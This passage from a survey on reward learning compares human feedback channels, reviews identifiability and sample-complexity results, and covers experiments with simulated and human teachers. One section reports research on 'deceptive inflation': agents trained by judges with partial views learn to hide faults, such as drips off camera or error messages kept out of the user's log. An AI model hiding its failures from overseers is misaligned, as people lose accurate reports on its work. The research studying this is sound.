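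Suppose the arm has been taking the wide detour, so the person expects it to do so again, but this time it takes the short route. The person's neural response then amounts to a comparison between the two routes. It would give the agent the same 0.74 bits if the agent could read it directly, but only 0.22 bits through a decoder that is right 80% of the time.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of β. Its second column replaces the single wide detour with eight equally good ones, for a total of ten routes.

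| Reliability of the person | Demonstration, 3 routes | Demonstration, 10 routes | Best comparison | Decoded signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly random (β = 0.1) | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| Moderate (β = 1) | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Never slips | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.92 | 0.25 |

The information each channel can supply is limited. A choice among N routes supplies at most log₂ N bits, and a comparison supplies at most one. A good/bad signal decoded with 80% accuracy supplies at most about 0.28 bits, because the decoder's errors leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty about each response. That figure assumes that good and bad events are equally common and that the decoder misreads both equally often. If the robot is already competent and only one event in twenty is an error, the same decoder supplies about 0.06 bits per event. The agent's own uncertainty also limits how much it can learn.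 A choice among ten routes could carry 3.32 bits, but an agent deciding between three goals can use at most 1.58 of them.

Ranking the channels by information per second changes their order. On the invented timings used earlier, a demonstration takes 30 seconds, comparing the short route with the wide detour takes 17 (13 to watch and 4 to choose), and watching the short route for a decoded signal takes 4. With β = 1 and three routes, the demonstration gives 0.037 bits per second, the comparison 0.044 and the decoded signal 0.055. The decoded signal gives the least information per reading but the most per second, at least for its first few readings. In a task this small, though, the time needed to fit an electrode cap would cancel that advantage.

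### Why more options can mean less information

The ten-route column shows that a demonstration can carry less information than a comparison, even though a demonstrator chooses from far more options than a judge does. A nearly random demonstrator usually takes one of the eight detours, and which detour they take reveals nothing about their goal. A comparison limits the choice to two routes whose ranking depends strongly on the goal. At β = 0.1, the comparison carries about twice as much information as the demonstration.

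*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found the same reversal in simulated grid worlds. The researchers gave the simulated person the same β in every channel and measured the information gain from the best available question of each type. Comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when the person was erratic, but less informative when the person was reliable.

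Their explanation uses a toy problem in which the reward concerns one of N possible issues, and the agent doesn't know which. Each issue has two extreme options and many cautious ones, and choosing an extreme option shows more clearly where the person stands. An erratic demonstrator usually picks a cautious option because there are more of them. A comparison can force a choice between the extremes, but the agent has only a one-in-N chance of asking about the right issue. With a single issue, comparisons reveal more than demonstrations at every β. With several, which reveals more can depend on β. Much of what a comparison can reveal thus depends on whoever selects the pair, whereas a demonstration can reveal a concern that nobody thought to ask about.

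The agent's estimate of β also affects what it infers. Suppose a person who wants to protect the laptop fumbles the controls and demonstrates the short route. After this one mistake, an agent that assumes β = 1 lowers its probability for the true goal from 33% to 0.6%. With an assumed β of 0.1, the probability falls only to 26%. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They recommend erring toward a low estimate of β.

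They also tested a way to estimate β from people's feedback on reward functions they had already been told. Seven volunteers each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Fitting β separately for each channel improved learning from demonstrations and helped most when the agent could choose which type of question to ask. It made little difference for comparisons, which the volunteers answered almost perfectly. However, the researchers had deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery, so the study doesn't show that demonstrations are usually the less reliable channel.

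### Demonstrations early, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues let an agent choose between the two channels as it learned. They used eight grid worlds of 25 × 25 squares, four for learning and four for testing, with rewards that depended on the squares' colours. The agent asked ten questions, each time picking the one it expected to rule out the most candidate rewards, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 true reward functions.

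Demonstrations ruled out many candidate reward functions at first but few after that, while comparisons ruled them out more slowly but eventually left a smaller set. An agent with access to both started with demonstrations and then switched to comparisons. It learned a more accurate reward than demonstrations alone produced, with fewer questions than comparisons alone required.

This pattern makes sense for an error-free teacher like the one in the simulation. A perfect demonstration shows that one route beats every alternative between the same two points, which rules out many candidates at once. Further demonstrations mostly confirm what the agent has already learned, but a comparison can still add information by pairing two inferior routes that no good demonstrator would take. The finding also fits the "never slips" row of the table above, but Ghosal and colleagues' results are a reason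 not to extend it to erratic teachers.

Two design choices favoured demonstrations. The agent rated demonstrations by how many candidates they would leave on average, but rated comparisons by how many they would leave in the worst case. It also counted all questions equally, regardless of how long a person would take to answer them.

### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Identifiability concerns what would remain unknown even with unlimited feedback. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to the reward would leave each kind of data unchanged. No algorithm can detect those changes from that data alone.

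A perfect demonstrator reveals the least. On the original desk, without the neighbour, their recordings look the same whether c is 2 or 200. A noisy demonstrator's mistakes reveal more, as they do with labels, but two kinds of change still cannot be detected.

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. It is like adding a bonus when a robot arm enters the far side of the desk and subtracting the same amount when it leaves. These changes cancel over the route, so they never change which action is best.

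Demonstrations also can't reveal how reward is divided among the possible outcomes of one action. Suppose a fast turn spills the coffee one time in ten. The demonstrator must choose whether to make the turn before knowing if it will spill, so the choice depends only on the average reward. That average is zero if a clean turn is worth 10 and a spill −90, and also if both are worth zero. Demonstrations therefore can't distinguish a person who dreads spills from one who doesn't mind them. Someone comparing recordings can see which turn spilled, so their preferences can reveal the difference.

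| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that it can't detect |
|---|---|
| Perfect demonstrations | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the demonstrator visits |
| Noisy demonstrations | Potential shaping, and redistribution between outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | None |
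| Error-free comparisons of segments | At least multiplying every reward by the same positive number |

The table leaves out rewards for events that can't occur, and it assumes that the learner knows β. Comparisons reveal the most in theory, because unlimited noisy comparisons of segments would determine the whole reward function. Demonstrations could then add value only by taking less human time or by showing the agent how to do the task.

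*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives the same ranking when teachers make no errors and rewards are weighted sums of features. A demonstration shows only that a trajectory is better than the alternatives from the same starting point, while a comparison can rank any two trajectories. In the coffee task, perfect demonstrations show that c is above 1.5. Asking the same person to compare the short route with the wide detour also shows whether c is above 2.5.

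These rankings depend on the model of human error as much as on the data. Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones only because mistakes that follow the formula show how strong a preference is. Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of noise wouldn't show this, and that real demonstrators rarely fit the models perfectly.

People may also have conflicting goals that no single number can represent. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let the judge call two trajectories incomparable, as when one is faster and the other safer. Christiano and colleagues' program discarded such pairs, but Drago and colleagues use them to infer a separate reward for each objective. But they prove that no model that handles all possible answers sensibly can have a convex loss, so training may settle on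 a poor solution. Their method also requires designers to know the number of objectives in advance.

### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Feedback that leaves the reward ambiguous can still be enough to find the best route. If the robot arm will always work at the same desk, every reward that fits the perfect demonstrations leads to the same best route. Even at that desk, error-free comparisons can be insufficient if chance is involved, because a ranking of outcomes doesn't show whether saving three seconds is worth a 10% risk of a spill.

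Changes to the environment cause more trouble. Suppose the designers install a steadier arm that spills on only one fast turn in a hundred. The reward that gives 10 for a fast turn without a spill and −90 for one with a spill now averages 9 per fast turn, while the reward that gives zero for both still averages zero. Both rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, but they now lead to different decisions about whether to turn fast. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a reward can depend on an action's outcome, one learned from demonstrations may be completely wrong wherever the new environment behaves differently.

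Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much loss the ambiguity could cause. The feasible set contains every reward that fits the feedback. They choose the behaviour with the smallest worst-case loss across this set, whereas most algorithms pick one reward from it arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. They call this smallest worst-case loss the feedback's "uninformativeness" for the intended use.

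Suppose perfect demonstrations have shown that c is above 1.5, and the designers know that it is below 10. The arm moves to a larger desk, where going round the laptop takes 11 seconds and earns 9 points, while crossing still earns 16 − 2c. If the arm must commit to one route, crossing could lose up to 13 points compared with the better choice, and going round could lose up to 4. It should go round, so the uninformativeness is 4. Now the person compares the short route with the wide detour on the old desk. If they prefer the detour, c is above 2.5 and the worst loss falls to 2. If they prefer the short route, c is below 2.5, so crossing is always better and the worst loss is zero. No further demonstration on the old desk could have provided this information.

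### How many examples learning takes

For finite data, sample-complexity results estimate how many examples guarantee a given level of performance. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies questions with many acceptable answers. If the true reward belongs to a known list of candidates and the demonstrator always answers correctly, the number of demonstrations needed to come within ε of the demonstrator's performance grows in proportion to log(number of candidates)/ε. With a million candidates and ε = 0.01, that is about 1,400 demonstrations, up to a constant factor. The number needed does not depend on how many correct answers each question has. Behavioural cloning, which chooses the policy that makes the recorded answers most likely, can fail in this setting. Weaker demonstrators slow learning.

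*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) shows that a learner can keep the fast 1/ε rate without a perfect demonstrator if it may submit two or more answers to each question.

Two other papers compare the kinds of feedback directly. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) analyses learners that see every correct answer, one correct answer (resembling a demonstration), or only whether their own answer was correct (resembling a good/bad signal). *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies learners that answer a sequence of questions. It gives examples in which a learner's excess loss over the best available rule can stay constant if the learner sees every correct answer, but grow in proportion to the number of questions if the feedback is weaker.

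Results on preferences appear to conflict. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the same guarantee for a learner that sees only preferences as for one that receives a numerical score for each attempt. But *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that training a language model on preferences can fail to improve it, or even make it much worse, however many preferences people provide. The results probably differ because preferences carry more information in the first paper. Its judge chooses between two trajectories with a probability that depends on both, so repeated answers can show how much better one is than the other. The second paper concerns ordinal data, which records only which answer is better. The same distinction separates noisy from error-free comparisons in the identifiability results.

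All these guarantees are stated in numbers of examples and leave out the time a person takes to produce each one, so they can't show which channel adds more value.

### Judging what one cannot perform

The argument that people can judge behaviour they couldn't produce, as a coach does, depends on four premises:

1. Some people know what they want from a task but can't perform it well.
2. Judging a finished trajectory takes less skill than producing one.
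3. A learner may mistake a lack of skill for a preference.
4. The person's judgment reflects what actually happened.

If all four hold, judgments can convey wishes that the same person's demonstrations would misrepresent.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but a beginner who improves can still be informative. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer watching someone learn. If the observer knows only that the learner's average loss shrinks towards zero, it can identify the best action but not how the others compare. If the learner's choices come to follow the noisy pattern of the standard formula, the observer can recover the rewards, apart from an overall constant. The argument for judging is therefore strongest when the person never masters the task.

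Ghosal and colleagues offer some support for the second premise. People with mistaken beliefs about how the controls respond will plan bad demonstrations, but those beliefs don't affect how they compare two trajectories that have already happened. This assumes that people judge trajectories by adding up rewards. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicts people's choices better, and judging regret means imagining what would have happened next. Someone who wrongly believes that the arm can't stop quickly may reject a clip in which it approaches the laptop at a safe speed. The premise is therefore more likely to hold for complete trajectories than for short clips.

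The fumbled demonstration in the coffee task illustrates the third premise. A lower β makes the agent's inferences less sensitive to random slips but helps less with systematic errors. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, fitting β did not help the agent learn from demonstrators who overestimated their chances of a good outcome.

### When the judge sees only part of what happened

The fourth premise is the weakest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses judges who see only part of an agent's behaviour. These judges have to guess the rest, and their beliefs about what happened become the grounding function. They choose between the trajectories they imagine, but the learning algorithm treats their choices as if they had seen everything.

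Suppose the coffee arm's short route always drips onto the keyboard, out of the camera's view. The person doesn't mind the arm crossing the laptop but would subtract 11 points for a drip, which makes the short route worth 5, compared with 13 for the long route. If the judge thinks there is only a 10% chance of a drip, the short route looks worth 14.9, and the arm will learn to take it even with unlimited labels. A judge who thought the chance of a drip was above 27% would choose correctly.

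Lang and colleagues use the example of a software assistant that can hide error messages from the log its user reads. They prove that when labels from a judge with this kind of limited view produce a suboptimal policy, the policy has at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the policy leads the judge to overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best policy. In overjustification, the policy sacrifices real performance to correct the judge's underestimates. For example, a robot arm might take a slow route to stay in view of the camera. Neither definition requires the agent to intend to mislead anyone. The proof assumes that each state always looks the same to the judge. The argument also extends to DPO.

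Telling the algorithm what the judge believes may not be enough to identify what the judge values. In the coffee example, the labels reveal only the average value of the clip, 0.9 × (value if clean) + 0.1 × (value if it drips). A clean crossing worth 16 and a dripping one worth 5 average 14.9, but so do values of 15 and 14, which would mean that drips hardly matter. No number of labels can distinguish these two possibilities. In other situations, the remaining comparisons resolve the ambiguity. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which ordinary training failed, and an algorithm given the judge's beliefs found the best policy in three of them. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity remained.

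This limit also applies to neural signals, because people don't produce error potentials about things they can't perceive. Someone in the room might hear the drip or smell the coffee, but they could also report the problem by pressing a button.

The signal might add information that the person has but a single label leaves out. An error potential is tied to a moment, so it could show which part of the route caused concern, if the decoder is accurate. A program that divides the four-second route into eight half-second windows and misreads 20% of them will raise an average of 1.6 false alarms when the person notices nothing wrong. Surprise could also reveal what the person expected. A learner needs some account of the person's beliefs to correct for what the person can't see. This use is speculative and would require a decoder that can tell surprise from disapproval.

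## Experiments with simulated teachers

A simulated teacher is a program that gives feedback based on a reward function the researchers already know, so they can measure exactly how far the learned reward differs from the true one. They can also set how often the teacher makes mistakes, which is hard to do with people.

Using programs as teachers also saves human time. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, one of the broadest studies of this kind, uses five sets of 10,000 comparisons in each of ten environments. At the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, people would have needed 400 to 700 hours to supply these comparisons, and the benchmark also covers five other types of feedback.

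### Programming the mistakes

The simplest simulated teacher always prefers the segment with the higher total reward. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, treats this as unrealistic and adds several human failings:

- A stochastic teacher chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula.
- A short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the first step of a 50-step clip counts only 0.6% as much as the last.
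- A mistaken teacher flips a fixed share of its answers.
- Some teachers skip the question if both clips are poor, or call two clips equal if their totals are close.

Researchers still use these models. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tests its method with 10% mistakes and 10% skipped questions, then with 20% mistakes and 25% skipped questions.

The choice of teacher model matters because it affects which pairs are mislabeled. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that a stochastic teacher errs mostly on close pairs, whereas a mistaken teacher errs on easy and hard pairs alike. If c = 10, the short coffee route earns 17 points less than the long one. A stochastic teacher with β = 1 would get this comparison wrong about once in 24 million times, but a mistaken teacher that flips 10% of its answers would get it wrong once in ten.

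People's mistakes probably depend on what they can see. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, programmed teachers that mislabel particular kinds of pairs, such as those with similar movements or those for which the current reward model predicts nearly equal total rewards. They tested these teachers with RIME, a learning method designed to detect and correct wrong labels. When 30% of the labels for a simulated running robot were wrong, the agent scored an average of 473 with random errors and 182 with errors on the pairs with the closest predicted totals. With 40% wrong, the scores were 309 and 2. On a walking task with 30% errors, however, random errors lowered the score more, and scores varied widely between the five runs.

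The same researchers used vision-language models, which interpret images as well as text, as teachers for the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The smallest model mislabelled 46% of pairs, barely better than guessing, yet the agent trained on its labels scored −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent trained with the same share of random errors. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model making most of its mistakes on nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little harm. Errors are probably more harmful on pairs to which the reward model gives the most similar scores, because they reverse the evidence where the reward model has the least information. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the errors will do.

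### Six types of feedback in ten environments

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* uses ten environments: six simulated robots that learn to walk, run or swim, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. The researchers trained expert agents on the true reward and saved copies at 20 points during training. They recorded clips of up to 50 steps from these copies, so the clips range from clumsy to skilled. For each environment, they generated 10,000 items of each feedback type.

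| Type | How the program generated it | Loss used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Sorted the clip's discounted return into one of ten equal-width bands | Squared error |
| Comparison | Preferred the clip with the higher return, leaving out very close pairs | Cross-entropy |
| Demonstration | Ran the experts from the clip's starting state and kept the best run if it beat the clip | Cross-entropy, against random behaviour |
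| Correction | Paired the same expert run with the clip it improved on | Cross-entropy |
| Description | Grouped similar state–action pairs into 10,000 clusters and gave the average reward of each | Squared error |
| Descriptive preference | Picked the cluster with the higher average reward | Cross-entropy |

The researchers trained a separate reward model on each type of feedback, froze it, and used it to train a new agent. Comparisons are the usual choice in practice, but other types matched or beat them across the environments. Descriptions and descriptive preferences usually worked best, though demonstrations worked best on the swimming task. In three environments, some types produced agents as good as the experts. On the swimming task and with a four-legged robot, agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

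Matching the experts was a stricter test in some environments than in others. The four experts used for the two-legged walker scored between 3,717 and 5,860, while those for the humanoid scored between 5,683 and 6,255.

The success of descriptions is less surprising given how much information they carry. Ten thousand clips of 50 steps contain at most 500,000 state–action pairs, so each cluster averages about 50 similar pairs. A description is therefore close to a direct reading of the true reward function at one point, and the agent gets 10,000 of them. A rating reduces the total reward for 50 steps to one of ten levels, and a comparison gives only an ordering. The researchers acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult. A person would have to put an exact number on an average of joint angles and motor commands that may not match any moment in the recordings.

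The ranking also depends on having plenty of data. When the researchers reduced the number of items, comparisons held up relatively well, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. This difference may partly be an artefact, because the program kept the rating bands and clusters it had calculated from the full dataset.

Comparisons and demonstrations don't take equal effort either. With the timings from the coffee example, 10,000 comparisons would take about 42 hours and 10,000 demonstrations about 83. This still understates the effort of demonstrating, because each demonstration here starts from wherever the learner happened to be, and a person would have to take over a humanoid robot that might already be falling.

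### Why a reward can look wrong and still work

The researchers also measured how closely each learned reward tracked the true one on fresh data. On the locomotion tasks, the rewards learned from most feedback types correlated highly with the true reward, but those learned from demonstrations and corrections did not. Yet a humanoid trained with the reward learned from demonstrations reached near-expert performance. With the four-legged robot, even rewards that closely tracked the true one produced mediocre agents.

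The training method probably explains much of this. The program turned each demonstration into a preference for the expert's run over random behaviour, which trains the reward model to distinguish skilled movement from random movement. These preferences provide little evidence about which of two skilled steps is worth more, so the correlation is lower, but an agent trained on this reward still learns to move like the expert. This is consistent with theory, since potential shaping can change the rewards throughout a task without changing the best policy.

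The benchmark uses demonstrations as 10,000 preference labels, in which one option is always excellent and the other is random, rather than as recordings to copy. The researchers found that random behaviour worked better as the alternative than other imperfect attempts, so a different choice might have changed the result.

### How noise affected each type

To simulate imperfect teachers, the researchers added Gaussian noise, cut off at the ends of the scale. They call the noise level β, but here a higher value means more error. At β = 0.5, the error in a mid-scale rating has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points out of 10. For comparisons, they added noise to the returns and flipped the label if the order changed, so most errors occurred in pairs with similar returns. For demonstrations, they shifted the recorded states and actions.

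As noise increased, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons tracked the true reward much less closely. Rewards learned from descriptions were more stable, while those learned from demonstrations tracked the true reward poorly from the start, and noise affected them less. The agents were often more robust than these results would imply, and moderate noise sometimes improved their performance, especially with corrections. The researchers suggest that moderate noise stopped the reward model from giving too much weight to small differences between clips.

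The noise in the demonstrations doesn't resemble human error. When a person's hand slips, the robot ends up somewhere new and the demonstration continues from there, so one slip can ruin everything that follows. The experiments instead add jitter to a finished recording, which leaves it centred on the expert's path. Demonstrations from people may therefore be less stable than these results suggest. The researchers admit that this noise is simplistic, and that their comparisons may understate human error because they leave out misclicks and misunderstandings.

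### Averaging reward models or fitting one

Combining types of feedback should help if they have different strengths, so the benchmark tests an ensemble that rescales the outputs of the six reward models to a common range and averages them. A second version gives more weight to models whose predictions have lower uncertainty. The ensemble matched the best single type with one running robot, but with the two-legged walker it did no better than the average single type and sometimes did worse. In a preliminary experiment with a similar running robot, every pair of types that didn't include corrections did better than either type alone, so including a weak type can make the combination worse.

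Averaging also ignores how much evidence lies behind each model. A reward learned from one demonstration gets the same vote as a reward learned from 64 preferences. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, instead fit a single reward to all the feedback at once:

P(reward | all feedback) ∝ P(reward) × P(preferences | reward) × P(demonstrations | reward) × …

Each factor has its own formula. Preferences, for example, follow the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that a supervisor stops the agent at a given step is 1 − exp(−λG), where G is the regret the agent has recently built up and λ is the supervisor's strictness. With λ = 0.5, the chance is 39% when G = 1 and 78% when G = 3. Calculating the result exactly would be too slow for most tasks, so a neural network approximates it.

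On three small grid worlds, the researchers gave the learner 64 preferences, 64 ratings, 256 stops and a single demonstration. For a simulated lunar lander, they used 32 demonstrations and 256 each of preferences, ratings and stops. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than random, and 100 means it matched an agent trained on the true reward. The last column comes from a separate test that used 64 items in total across all four types, or 256 for the lander.

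| Task | Preferences | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four | All four, shared total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 80 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 62 |
| Grid with a sparse reward | 80 | 95 | 59 | 90 | 100 | 53 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 47 | 60 | 46 | 95 | 46 |
| Lunar lander | 48 | 116 | 57 | 69 | 94 | 112 |

Averaging separate reward models scored 94 on the sparse grid, but only 55 on the cliff, 47 on the trap and 60 on the lander. In these experiments, fitting one reward jointly was the better way to use mixed feedback.

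The last column gives weaker support for collecting mixed feedback. In the main test, the grid-world learner with all four types of feedback had 385 items, far more than any learner with a single type. When the total was fixed, 64 preferences alone scored 70 on the sparse grid and 75 on the trap, well ahead of the four-way mixture. Some pairs did better, and demonstrations with ratings reached 99 on the cliff and 88 on the sparse grid. Baur and colleagues conclude that types of feedback complement each other, but that the benefit depends on how informative each type is for the task. Two further control tasks are little help in comparing combinations, because almost every combination scored close to 100 with a fixed total.

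The lander results also suggest that demonstrations would be the better use of time for this task, even if each took eight times as long to give as a preference, because training on 32 demonstrations led to a far higher score than training on 256 preferences. This assumes that people could land the craft as well as the program did. In the grid worlds, preferences were at a disadvantage because the clips came from an agent moving at random.

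### When one demonstration outweighs everything else

In another test, the researchers made one type of feedback much noisier without telling the learner. When the preferences became almost random, the learner's score with all four types on the cliff grid fell only from 100 to 90. Corrupting the ratings or the stops made no difference. When the demonstrator behaved erratically, the score fell to 38 on the cliff grid and from 100 to 50 on the sparse grid.

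The learner had only one demonstration in these tasks, so when it was bad, it outweighed the 384 other pieces of feedback. The learner had assumed too high a β, as with the fumbled coffee demonstration, and the extra feedback didn't correct for this.

### Choosing what to ask

The type of feedback may matter less than which examples the learner sees. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* simulates a perfect teacher who gives demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops. With five items of each in one small grid world, demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards the most and stops the least. With 15 to 20 items, comparisons did nearly as well as demonstrations, but corrections and stops still left many possible rewards.

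The researchers taught agents across 40 different layouts and tested them on ten new ones. In one condition, a program that knew the true reward picked the most informative layouts and examples, and all four types of feedback produced perfect or nearly perfect behaviour on the new layouts. When the program picked at random, every type did worse. In a world containing lava, random stops beat random comparisons, because supervisors press stop when the agent is about to enter the lava, whereas two random clips rarely differ in whether the agent touches it.

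A real learner couldn't pick examples this way because it doesn't know the true reward. A person knows what they want but could hardly work out which of thousands of possible examples would rule out the most alternatives.

### What people bring that programs don't

Researchers have to assume how reliable a simulated teacher is. Baur and colleagues set β to 5 for preferences and to 5 or 10 for demonstrations, and only experiments with people could show whether those values are realistic. Ghosal and colleagues' simulations showed that results can depend heavily on these values. In most of these studies, the learner uses the same formula that generated the feedback. Even the tests with corrupted feedback mainly change how noisy the teacher is, so they can't show what would happen if people followed a different rule.

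Simulated teachers don't get tired, so their feedback doesn't get worse over a long session, as a person's can. In their survey, Metz and colleagues treat a person's knowledge and exhaustion as part of the state that produces feedback, along with the task and the earlier conversation. Researchers could program a teacher that gets worse over time, but they would first need to know how quickly people tire when comparing clips and when steering a robot.

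People also teach strategically. They might exaggerate a demonstration to make a point, or stop praising a robot for something it now does every time. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tried to make its ratings more human by basing them on regret instead of total reward. The two were nearly the same in the locomotion tasks, and the main experiments used total reward. Those tasks were therefore poorly suited to showing the difference that Knox and colleagues found in people.

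The benchmark leaves out neural signals and other implicit feedback on the grounds that such feedback must eventually be converted into an explicit reward signal. That is true mathematically, but converting it is the hard part. A program could simulate a neural signal by generating good/bad ratings and flipping 20% of them, but the agent's success would then depend on the chosen error rate and on the assumption that the simulated brain reacts to the right events. Adding artificial noise to a real decoder at least starts from a recording. A simulation can estimate how accurate a neural signal would have to be to help an agent, but measuring the actual accuracy requires people wearing sensors.

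## Experiments in which people teach through one channel at a time

Most experiments with human teachers are small, and several record how teaching felt without training an agent on the results.

### Ratings against preferences

Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, had 30 people teach a real humanoid robot, Pepper, to play cup-and-ball, a children's game in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. The cup was attached to Pepper's hand. An experimenter first guided the robot's arm through a movement that missed, and every session started from that movement. Half of the volunteers rated each attempt from one to five stars, while the other half watched two attempts and picked the better one. A session ended after five catches in a row or 80 attempts.

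The two groups needed different learning algorithms. With ratings, the robot tried ten random variations of its movement, then shifted towards those with the most stars. With preferences, it tried two opposite variations and adopted the one the person picked. The researchers made the variations shrink at the same rate in both.

Robots taught with preferences first caught the ball after an average of 19 attempts, compared with 36 for ratings. The 19 attempts required only about ten choices from people, while the 36 attempts required 36 ratings. Over whole sessions, 30% of attempts succeeded with preferences and 18% with ratings. Each group had only 15 people, however, and a rough calculation suggests that the true advantage in reaching the first catch could be anything from one attempt to more than 30.

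The two methods did not differ significantly in session length or reported workload. Sessions averaged 7.2 minutes with preferences and 6.5 with ratings, and people reported workloads of 2.1 and 1.9, respectively, on a five-point scale. *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning* (Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer, 2025) cites this experiment as showing that people found comparing easier than rating, but the experiment's questionnaires don't support that.

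To find out whether the people or the algorithms had caused the gap, Hindemith and colleagues repeated the experiment with two cameras in place of the teacher. The cameras measured how close the ball came to the cup, and each algorithm ran 30 times.

| Judge | Feedback | First catch (average attempt) | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Preferences | 18.9 | 30% |
| People | One to five stars | 36.0 | 18% |
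| Cameras | Preferences | 27.9 | 19% |
| Cameras | Measured distance | 24.1 | 25% |

When cameras gave the feedback, the rating algorithm had a significantly higher success rate than the preference algorithm, and both made their first catch at about the same time. The researchers conclude that people are better at giving preferences than ratings. That seems mostly right, but the cameras gave the rating algorithm an exact distance, whereas people had only five stars, so some of the loss with human ratings may come from the coarse scale rather than poor judgment. The robot also learned faster from people's preferences than from the cameras'. This may be chance, or it may be because a few volunteers considered the ball's momentum, which the cameras ignored.

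### Shifting standards and encouragement

Interviews after the sessions suggest that the ratings went wrong because some raters changed their standards. At least six of the 15 did so, typically giving five stars at first when the ball came near the rim, then reserving high scores for catches once they had seen one. Nobody who gave preferences reported changing their strategy.

Suppose a rater gives five stars to the third attempt in a batch of ten, which hits the rim, and then the seventh goes in. The rater can't score the seventh any higher, so the robot treats the two movements as equally good. An algorithm that keeps every rating would also retain the five-star ratings for early near misses after the rater had stopped thinking of them as good.

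Two raters also said they gave extra stars to motivate the robot. Beierling and colleagues say people commonly reward an action too generously to push the learner in that direction. This habit conflicts with the assumption that a reward from a person means the same thing as a reward from a program. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal set out to test that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, using untrained teachers and a simulated robot. An agent that treats encouragement as an ordinary reward will repeat behaviour that the person considered only promising.

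People rate inconsistently even when they have no motive to exaggerate. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) collected ratings from eight people, who often gave different scores to trajectories with similar returns. Agents trained on these ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings, so a good algorithm can tolerate some of this inconsistency.

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion from Hindemith and colleagues. In its experiments, ratings could teach an agent better than preferences, and people found rating less demanding, discouraging and frustrating. One likely reason the agent learned better is that the algorithm adapts to how each person uses the scale. If a strict rater calls 60 of 100 clips "bad", 30 "okay" and 10 "good", the algorithm sorts the clips by predicted return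 and puts the boundaries after the 60th and the 90th. For a lenient rater who calls only 20 clips bad, the first boundary comes after the 20th. But the algorithm uses one set of boundaries for all of a person's ratings, so it can't detect a standard that shifts halfway through.

The two experiments also used different tasks, so they don't show whether ratings or preferences are better in general. They do suggest that which is better depends on how the algorithm uses the feedback. The difference in how teaching felt may have a simpler cause, since rating requires watching and remembering one clip instead of two.

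A slider can combine some advantages of both. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people compared two trajectories and could use a slider to show how strongly they preferred one. The robot learned significantly more from the slider than from plain choices, although people ranked plain choices as slightly easier and, surprisingly, didn't consider the slider more expressive.

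Opinions from people who haven't taught are less informative. In *User Perception of Teachable Robots*, Tarakli and Di Nuovo (2023) showed 138 people videos of an experimenter teaching a small robot, either with good/bad feedback or with preferences. Viewers considered the two methods equally easy to use. But the experimenter in the videos never made a mistake, and the researchers had staged the robot's progress, so the viewers could not discover what was difficult.

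Shifting standards may also affect neural signals. If error potentials depend on what a person expects, a near miss might produce no response early in training and a clear one later, once the person expects catches. Even a perfect decoder would pass this shift on to the agent.

### Is comparing easier than demonstrating?

White and colleagues write that asking for preferences instead of demonstrations "can dramatically save human time", and many papers on preference learning start from a similar claim. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) tested this claim with 144 people recruited online. Half worked on a lunar lander game, in which a spacecraft has to land upright between two flags, and the other half on one-word captions for photographs.

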